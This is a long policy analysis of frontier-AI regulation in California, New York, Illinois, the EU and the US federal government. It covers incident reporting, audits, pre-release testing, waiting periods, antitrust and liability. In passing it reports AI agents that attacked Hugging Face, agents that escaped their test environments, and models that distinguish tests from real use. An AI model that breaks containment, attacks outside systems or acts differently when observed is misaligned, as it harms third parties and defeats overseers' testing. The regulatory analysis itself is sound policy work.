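California's legislators gave their reasons in the findings at the start of SB 53. They mentioned testimony at hearings, a report by experts whom the governor had convened, and "concern" that AI could have catastrophic capabilities. They cited no company leader's warning. They did note that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. New York's legislators repeated the point in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's law has no findings.

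SB 53 closely copies these practices. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own. Many developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests they have run on a new model. Developers can meet SB 53's duty to publish a report with a system card, if it contains the required information. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies would like a law that copies their existing practices, and SB 53 is very close to that.

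SB 53 did change the legal status of those practices. A company that publishes a framework now has to follow it, and can face a penalty for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Companies must also give the state incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use, information they could previously keep to themselves.

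Advocacy groups, not companies, sponsored SB 53. The California Legislature lists the sponsors as Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Scott Wiener wrote the bill after the governor vetoed his SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A California State Assembly committee's analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as taking a "very light-touch approach". A July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

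In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators granted a small part of this request. California can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but signing the European code doesn't count as compliance, and developers' other duties remain. Anthropic endorsed the bill, SB 53, on 8 September, three days after its last major amendments. Shen and Lim note in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that companies were divided over SB 53 and that even Anthropic would have preferred a consistent federal approach.

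SB 1047 addressed catastrophic AI risk with remedies that most of the large companies opposed. SB 53 addresses a similar risk with a remedy that Anthropic supported and that the leading companies had largely adopted already. The company leaders' warnings may have helped both bills get a hearing, but SB 53, the one that became law, reflects their preferences much more clearly. That doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. The governor's experts also recommended transparency, and a legislator who has lost a strict bill to a veto has good reason to write a milder one.

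### What New York's bill lost

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislators agreed to amend it. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives the original penalties, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the original definition of harm.

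| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Companies that spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm that counts | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of such harm | No such ban |
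| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dedicated office | None | Registers companies, charges them fees and writes rules |
| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The most important provision cut from the final law was the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk. It would have let the state argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release, whatever the company had promised. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* summarises an earlier text that also required a yearly independent audit, which the final law does not. The revenue test also exempts a start-up that spends $1 billion on training before it earns much revenue, although its model could be as dangerous as OpenAI's.

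The law is now stricter because it covers smaller disasters and lets the new office add reporting requirements without new legislation. Officials can therefore respond to a new kind of incident within months.

The later start had consequences within a year. Under the June text, the law would have taken effect around 19 March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its definition of a safety incident included events that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that an attack by hundreds of its agents was not a safety incident.

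Hochul said the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly complained that the bill was too broad and could bring multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations. Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Any of these could have influenced her, but the changes gave the industry much of what it wanted.

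Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, saw the result as a victory. In Governor Hochul's announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Bores says supporters defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Both accounts are plausible, since some companies wanted no law and others wanted California's law. Hochul praised the final text for creating a "unified benchmark" with California, and sharing one set of definitions across several states suits the companies too.

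### Who checks: Illinois's auditors and two California bills

Illinois legislators followed California and New York. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that they sought a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he accused many in Washington of being captive to special interests that profit from having no regulation, according to the Daily Herald.

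Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether it has complied with the law's main duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company may forbid note-taking or make the auditor read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

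This arrangement still has weaknesses. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a version with the permitted redactions. The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, so a company with a lax framework can pass easily.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns about the audits raised by Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and an advocacy group. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Legislators also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits under the Act. Anthropic therefore helped shape the audit rule, but the law still requires more outside checking than SB 53,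 which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. The 72-hour deadline is also much shorter than the 15 days Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

Two California bills addressed who should check AI systems, but neither was in force at the start of December 2026. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. These organisations resemble the private regulators that *Regulatory Markets* proposed, and there is the same danger that they would be lenient towards the companies paying them. The bill would also have made it harder for injured people to win in court. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed people to report auditors' misconduct.

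### The EU's stronger powers

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. The final Act imposed binding duties but gave codes a large role. Under Article 55, a provider can use an approved code of practice to show that it complies, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.

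Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the duties behind the code. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Unlike SB 53, the Act thus requires a company to reduce the danger as well as describe it. Much of what a company reports goes to officials rather than the public, so Europeans may be better protected than Californians but know less about the models.

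The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It is also building secure facilities to test advanced models. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could face a Commission fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the most that California can seek for a single violation.

EU legislators agreed on these powers in 2023, so the warnings of 2026 had little influence on them. OpenAI and Mistral had lobbied to soften the Act. The Act is therefore the best evidence that a legislature can regulate advanced AI strictly without waiting for the leading companies to ask.

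### The White House accord

No US federal statute imposes comparable duties, although members of Congress have introduced several bills. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit.

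For companies that develop frontier models, the accord is less demanding than existing Illinois law. It came 17 days after Amodei's call for slower progress, so the warnings may well have prompted it, but the government accepted none of the speed limits he had proposed. A regulator could still use a broken promise against a company that had advertised its compliance to customers, because American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims.

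### Enforcement by December 2026

California has had the longest time to enforce a transparency law, SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute shows how much enforcement depends on the wording of a document the company wrote. Vague promises are harder to enforce, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less or write less clearly.

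The Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary of incidents every year, starting from 1 January 2027. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the reporting duty has worked. The state's Department of Technology must also advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

The European Commission sent AI companies its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers under the EU AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent others to more than 30 companies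 that had not published summaries of their training data, so the first requests covered copyright as well as catastrophic risk. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Reporting deadlines can't solve that problem. The Commission can open a formal investigation, but it always requests information first.

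New York has prepared for its law to take effect. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and large developers must register by 1 January through a portal that is already open, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the companies' safety frameworks. These reviews could partly make up for the lack of an audit, though the state still can't reject a framework it finds inadequate.

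From that day, a large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration. The statute gives the office no power to refuse registration because a model is dangerous, though the rule looks like a licence. A spokesperson wouldn't say how the state would treat a company that failed to register. The penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a company with more than $500 million in revenue could ignore the rule for a year for $365,000 plus those fees.

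## What would a power to test, block or delay new models involve?

Neither Congress nor New York has given officials the power to block a dangerous model. A prior-approval rule would bar a company from releasing a model until it passed a required test. Stricter versions would also bar the company from using the model internally until then.

The federal government has so far only asked developers to cooperate. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that invites, but does not require, developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before they give "trusted partners" access. Proposals from the companies and from members of Congress go further, but they differ widely on what would happen when a model does badly.

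### Six proposals

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reproduces much of OpenAI's June blueprint and comments on it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) summarises the draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes the separate safety bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers Anthropic's October draft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out Amodei's November principles.

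| Proposal | Who has duties | Who examines the model or company | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Developers of the most capable models; no figure given | A federal testing centre before release; private auditors every year | Recommend changes, but not block |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Licensed private auditors every six months | Fine up to $1 million per violation per day |
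| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | A government agency or private testers it authorises | Block or deter release; fines tied to worldwide revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for larger companies | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest companies | Write rules, license verifiers, evaluate incident reports |
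| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Ask a federal judge to suspend a model |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier | A government agency or testers it authorises, plus embedded evaluators | Block training, internal use or release; extend a waiting period |

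None of these is law. The FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face had already led one Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, to try to add language on containing models to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill to add audits of recursive self-improvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, since Democrats will control both houses from January.

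### Deciding which models to cover

Anthropic's June framework and the FRONTIER Act both use computing power as a test. A company knows how much it will use before training begins, but learns what a model can do only during or after training. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The Decoder reports that, under Anthropic's framework, the thresholds would therefore be reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced with measures of capability. The framework's test of research spending would also cover the well-funded start-ups that the states' revenue tests exempt.

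OpenAI's November memo proposes limiting capability itself, partly by measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors score lower. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on which text the testers choose. A company can also make a finished model much better at hacking by rewarding successful attacks, without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could miss the abilities that most worry legislators.

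Under Amodei's fifth principle, the regulator could stop a model's training or use if the model reached a certain level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. This resembles the pledge that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February, except that the government would impose it on every frontier company.

### One model under Amodei's November plan

Amodei's plan is the strictest of the six. Suppose a company wants to train a new frontier model. It first has to assess the risks of doing so. If, halfway through training, the model becomes so good at hacking that the law requires stronger protection against theft than the company has, the regulator can halt training until the company improves its security.

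Training ends on 1 June. Before employees can use the model for ordinary work, the company must write another risk assessment, and the regulator can forbid internal use if testers find an unacceptable danger. Anthropic's June framework focused on release. That would have left a serious gap because, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype.

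If the new model is much more capable than the last, the company also has to wait before using it to improve the next model. A 60-day wait would end on 31 July and a 90-day wait on 30 August, unless the regulator extended it. The wait applies only to work on the next model, so the company could begin selling the new one as soon as it passed its tests. A rival might then buy access and use it to improve its own models, so the law would have to forbid that too.

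La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because a wait matters most when AI does most of the research. If a company needs 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last, a 90-day wait would cut its output from about three models a year to fewer than two. If AI shortened the work to ten days, the same wait would cut output from 36 models a year to fewer than four.

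The wait limits how many large steps a company can take, but not the size of each step. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Five successive gains of 8 per cent compound to 47 per cent, so the law should compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

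### Would the wait let China catch up?

David Sacks objects that mandatory testing would leave American models waiting in a queue while China pulled ahead. That objection applies even more strongly to a waiting period. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most, and two waits of 90 days could use up half a year of it if American companies made no progress in the meantime. Their researchers could keep working with older models, so they would make some progress, but nobody knows how much.

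Amodei would protect the lead by tightening controls on chips and other technology. That could make China less willing to cooperate. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that the American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model implies that if the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it, giving the follower fewer chips won't make it stop. It stops only once it sees catastrophe as worse. The article also questions whether countries could verify a speed limit. Satellites could count missiles under the arms treaties that Amodei cites, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' everyday questions.

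Verification is easier inside one country, because evaluators with access to a company's records can check which model did which research. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a long unilateral slowdown than against a test that takes a few weeks.

### How AI differs from aircraft and drugs

Amodei wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Its rules require that any failure that would destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which the agency interprets in its guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers calculate this probability from the known failure rates of parts, rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Crash investigators have spent decades finding out where such calculations go wrong.

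AI developers have no comparable failure rates. Copies of a model also share its faults, so one copy can't serve as an independent check on another. If a model behaves well in 3,000 trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000. To reach one in a billion, they would need about three billion trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

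Drug regulators can't calculate a drug's safety from the properties of its parts either. They compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, and they know which outcomes to count. Observer compares AI to drugs to argue that AI companies should keep developing models freely but be more cautious about releasing them. But an American drug company must also apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people. An AI model can harm outsiders during development too, so drug law is a better argument for regulating internal use than for leaving it unregulated.

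Speed is another difference. Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he wants drug regulators to move faster. An AI company may replace a model within months, so the findings of a slow test would mostly apply to models already replaced.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) expected that mature methods for managing AI risk could take decades to develop. He recommended trying rough methods and revising them often, and wanted policymakers to encourage this. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, and his advice suits companies that want to avoid detailed rules. But it is also a good reason to let a regulator change its tests without waiting for Congress.

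A duty to test would change little unless the results had consequences. As thezvi points out, the leading laboratories already test their models and hire outsiders to do so. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it takes more seriously. A regulator could avoid this by deciding before the test what each result would lead to. For example, it could bar release without extra safeguards if a model gives novices useful help with a pathogen in more than five of 100 trials. The threshold would be partly arbitrary, but the company couldn't choose it after seeing the result.

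### Who would do the testing

OpenAI's blueprint assigns testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that now tests models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would need its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could still be liable for severe harm.

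If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI could evaluate 10 models a year and companies released 20, half would reach the public without an evaluation. Companies could make this more likely by submitting their models at the same time. By contrast, when the FDA misses its target date for a new drug, the drug stays off the market. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI is late, or funding that keeps pace with the number of models.

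She thinks there is a legitimate reason not to let one government office decide what a company may publish. But she considers the arrangement weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor later liability can undo one. She also warns that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it tests, so those companies could influence what counts as dangerous.

Licensed private testers could add capacity. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects that if AI companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will compete to cause them the least trouble. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke an auditor's licence. He thinks the Act's weakness is that a company may have to hire an auditor and open its records but not fix what the auditor finds. Anthropic's October draft has the payment problem he describes. According to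 Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would let companies pay evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Khan thinks government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent because there are only about five frontier developers. Delegation has also failed in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

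The third option is an industry body under government supervision, like the one Hassabis proposed in July. Lau and colleagues report that the White House was considering something similar that month. Both are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which makes rules for brokers and can penalize them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of the rules and can overturn the penalties.

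Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in his 2023 book *Techlash* that innovators make the rules for a new technology until government steps in. An industry body could let AI companies keep making the rules under an official name. Karpf's point that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it also applies here. The financial authority oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single firm dominates it. An AI body would oversee about five and depend on them for money and experts. It would amount to self-regulation unless officials could write its rules, choose its inspectors and block a model it had approved.

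### Who could block a model, and how could a company appeal?

The Trump administration has already blocked models without a law designed to do so. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, and that it got no due process. Lau and colleagues add that Mythos 5 also went offline and that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

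The administration had earlier put Anthropic on a national security blacklist. Their dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Quartz. The June order may have been justified, but this history made it reasonable to suspect retaliation, which gives people a recent reason to fear political abuse of a blocking power. But the lack of a new statute didn't protect Anthropic, because officials found a way to block models without one.

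Anthropic's October draft addresses this fear by requiring a judge's order and allowing only the Commerce Department to seek one. Critics disliked the limits on other agencies, but those limits would have prevented the other agencies from issuing an order like the one in June.

The draft's standard of proof is harder to defend because the danger must be both foreseeable and imminent. A test might show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, even though nobody is known to be trying. A weapon might take months to build, so a judge could accept that the danger was real and still find that it wasn't imminent. Amodei's June framework required only a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which would be much easier to show.

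In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a certificate immediately, before any appeal is heard. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, which has 60 days to decide.

The order of these steps determines who bears the risk during the hearing. If a court takes 30 days, Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model running for that time, while the aviation approach could keep a harmless one off the market. Lost sales are usually easier to repair than the damage from a cyberattack. To make abuse harder, Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers in his June essay and protect companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Requiring the agency to give written reasons and allowing a quick appeal outside it would help enforce that protection.

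### Why the companies want an antitrust exemption

Companies may need an antitrust exemption to agree on a slowdown among themselves, but not to obey a waiting period set by law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and violations can bring prison sentences and triple damages. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei's September plan depended on a government exemption that would let rivals discuss common standards and limits on the pace of progress.

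A concern for safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. They argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

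The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute the AI companies, but customers and states could still sue. The Defense Production Act is a partial precedent. It lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

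Sacks's complaint that an exemption would create a cartel has some merit. If OpenAI and Anthropic both held back a cheaper model, customers would keep paying for the old one. An exemption could reduce this danger by covering safety standards and limits on training but not prices, customers or wages, and by requiring an official to attend the companies' meetings. A law that imposes the same wait on every company is safer for competition because the companies don't have to agree with each other, though Congress may take longer to pass it.

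### The dispute over state laws

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The draft Great American AI Act would give companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). New York will allow 72 hours. New York could keep its deadline if the federal rule were a minimum, but if the federal rule preempted New York's law, companies would have 15 days everywhere.

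The case for one national rule is fairly strong. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bullock says the federal government has far more capacity than any state to regulate distant technology companies. He would accept a federal law that replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk and imposed stronger versions of their duties.

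The Great American AI Act would displace much more state law. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Bullock thinks courts would consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain animals because it in effect controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law regulated. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if a company could comply only by training its model differently.

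Earlier attempts to override state laws offered much less in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt, in a defence bill, also failed. A month before the vote, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a weak national law could be as harmful as none if it blocked stricter state rules.

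Timing also matters, because a federal law could displace state laws before its own rules are ready. Suppose Congress displaced state laws in January 2027 and CAISI needed two years to write its rules and license auditors. Companies would face neither set of rules during those two years, and the federal rules would apply for only one year before they and the ban on state laws expired. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint, which would displace state laws on frontier safety even though methods for measuring some of the main risks don't yet exist.

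Anthropic has taken both sides of this dispute in 2026. Amodei's latest position is that states should be allowed to set stricter rules than a federal minimum in most areas. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, so Anthropic can show whether it holds that position by supporting or opposing the bill.

### Those who would stop development

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Their best argument against the other proposals is that testing may not work. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

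Suppose ten of every 100 models are dangerous and tests catch six of them. Four dangerous models get through instead of ten, so testing helps. But if official approval encouraged companies to release more than two and a half times as many models, more than ten dangerous ones would get through. And if a single model could end human life, letting four through would be a disaster even though the tests caught the other six.

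A ban avoids relying on tests only if its limit is easy to measure. The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a model exceeds human abilities in most functions. Officials could much more easily check whether a company used more than a fixed amount of computing power. But a limit on computing power would stop many harmless models and would need lowering as training methods improved.

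thezvi wants Amodei, who opposes a full pause partly for fear of authoritarian states, to say whether he would support one that bound every country. If he would, he and the supporters of a halt disagree mainly about whether governments could enforce it. If he wouldn't, they disagree about whether anyone can build such systems safely, and tests that miss four dangerous models in ten can't settle that.

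## Can a company's warning be used against it in court?

People harmed by AI can already sue, without waiting for Congress to agree on tests or a ban. Khan complains that AI executives often write as if no laws applied to their work, and she wants policymakers to start from existing law instead of the executives' essays. Product liability law covers defective or dangerous goods. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, forbids companies to act negligently or recklessly. Consumer-protection law forbids unfair and deceptive practices, and criminal law covers the worst conduct. Executives can also be personally liable.

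On this view, a leader's warning makes his own company more answerable for later harm, although it doesn't show what laws legislators should pass. If the company's product causes the harm he described, he can hardly claim that nobody foresaw it.

Criminal law is the hardest of these to apply. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and OpenAI denies that it meant its agents to break into anything. According to the Los Angeles Times, Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to treating such denials as final and wants prosecutors to find out what happened. A denial shouldn't end an investigation, but a past warning shows only that the company knew of the risk, which doesn't by itself prove the intent that some crimes require.

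### Why a court can hear the warning

Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it as evidence. Someone suing Anthropic therefore doesn't need the hearsay exception for statements against interest, which requires that the statement was against the speaker's interests and that the speaker is unavailable to testify.

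The rule also covers what employees say about their work while they still have the job. Amodei's essays therefore count as Anthropic's statements, but the warnings Coxon gave after he resigned do not. California's state courts have a narrower rule for employees, though it easily covers a chief executive who speaks for the company.

Only an opponent can use the rule, so Anthropic couldn't offer Amodei's essays as proof that it builds AI carefully. It could call him to testify, but he would face cross-examination.

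Altman's 2015 remark about the threat to humanity predates OpenAI, so it is harder to treat as the company's statement. A plaintiff could still offer it to show what Altman knew, because hearsay rules apply only to statements offered to prove that they are true. A judge can also exclude evidence if the risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value. In a case about bad tax advice, a judge might well exclude a remark about the end of the world for that reason.

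### Foreseeable harm and reasonable care

Negligence is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, notes that the duty to take such care covers a vast range of risky activities by default, including frontier AI development. But Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, points out that risky conduct is negligent only if the risk is unreasonable and the harm foreseeable.

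A warning mainly helps a plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable. The plaintiff must also show that the company acted unreasonably, which means identifying something it should have done. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose better monitoring of test agents costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million break-in. If the chance of a break-in is 1 per cent, the expected harm is $500,000 and the company can reasonably skip the monitoring. At 5 per cent, the expected harm is $2.5 million and skipping it is negligent. An internal memo with a 5 per cent estimate would therefore be very damaging, while an essay about AI escaping control one day would be little evidence of how likely this break-in was or what it would cost.

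Hand also decided a case that undermines the excuse that every laboratory is racing. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI. Courts ask what practice is reasonable, not just what is common, so even voluntary safety standards can carry legal weight.

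The harm must also be of the kind whose risk made the conduct careless. OpenAI's warnings about AI hacking help a company that OpenAI's agents have hacked, but are of little use to a family whose child died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. That family needs evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger to vulnerable users.

### Knowing about a risk and ignoring it

A company is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Recklessness can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish the company and deter others. In California, a plaintiff who seeks punitive damages for disregard of safety must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant consciously disregarded it. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also connect that disregard to an officer, director or managing agent. A chief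 executive's statements about a danger are therefore more useful to the plaintiff than a junior engineer's.

A company can know about a risk without ignoring it. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation could be fatal, and then operates carefully, is not reckless. To show similar care, Amodei could point to the four months for which Anthropic held back Mythos. A company is much harder to defend in court if its safety staff report that a test environment is insecure and managers run the test anyway.

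### Is building frontier AI like using dynamite?

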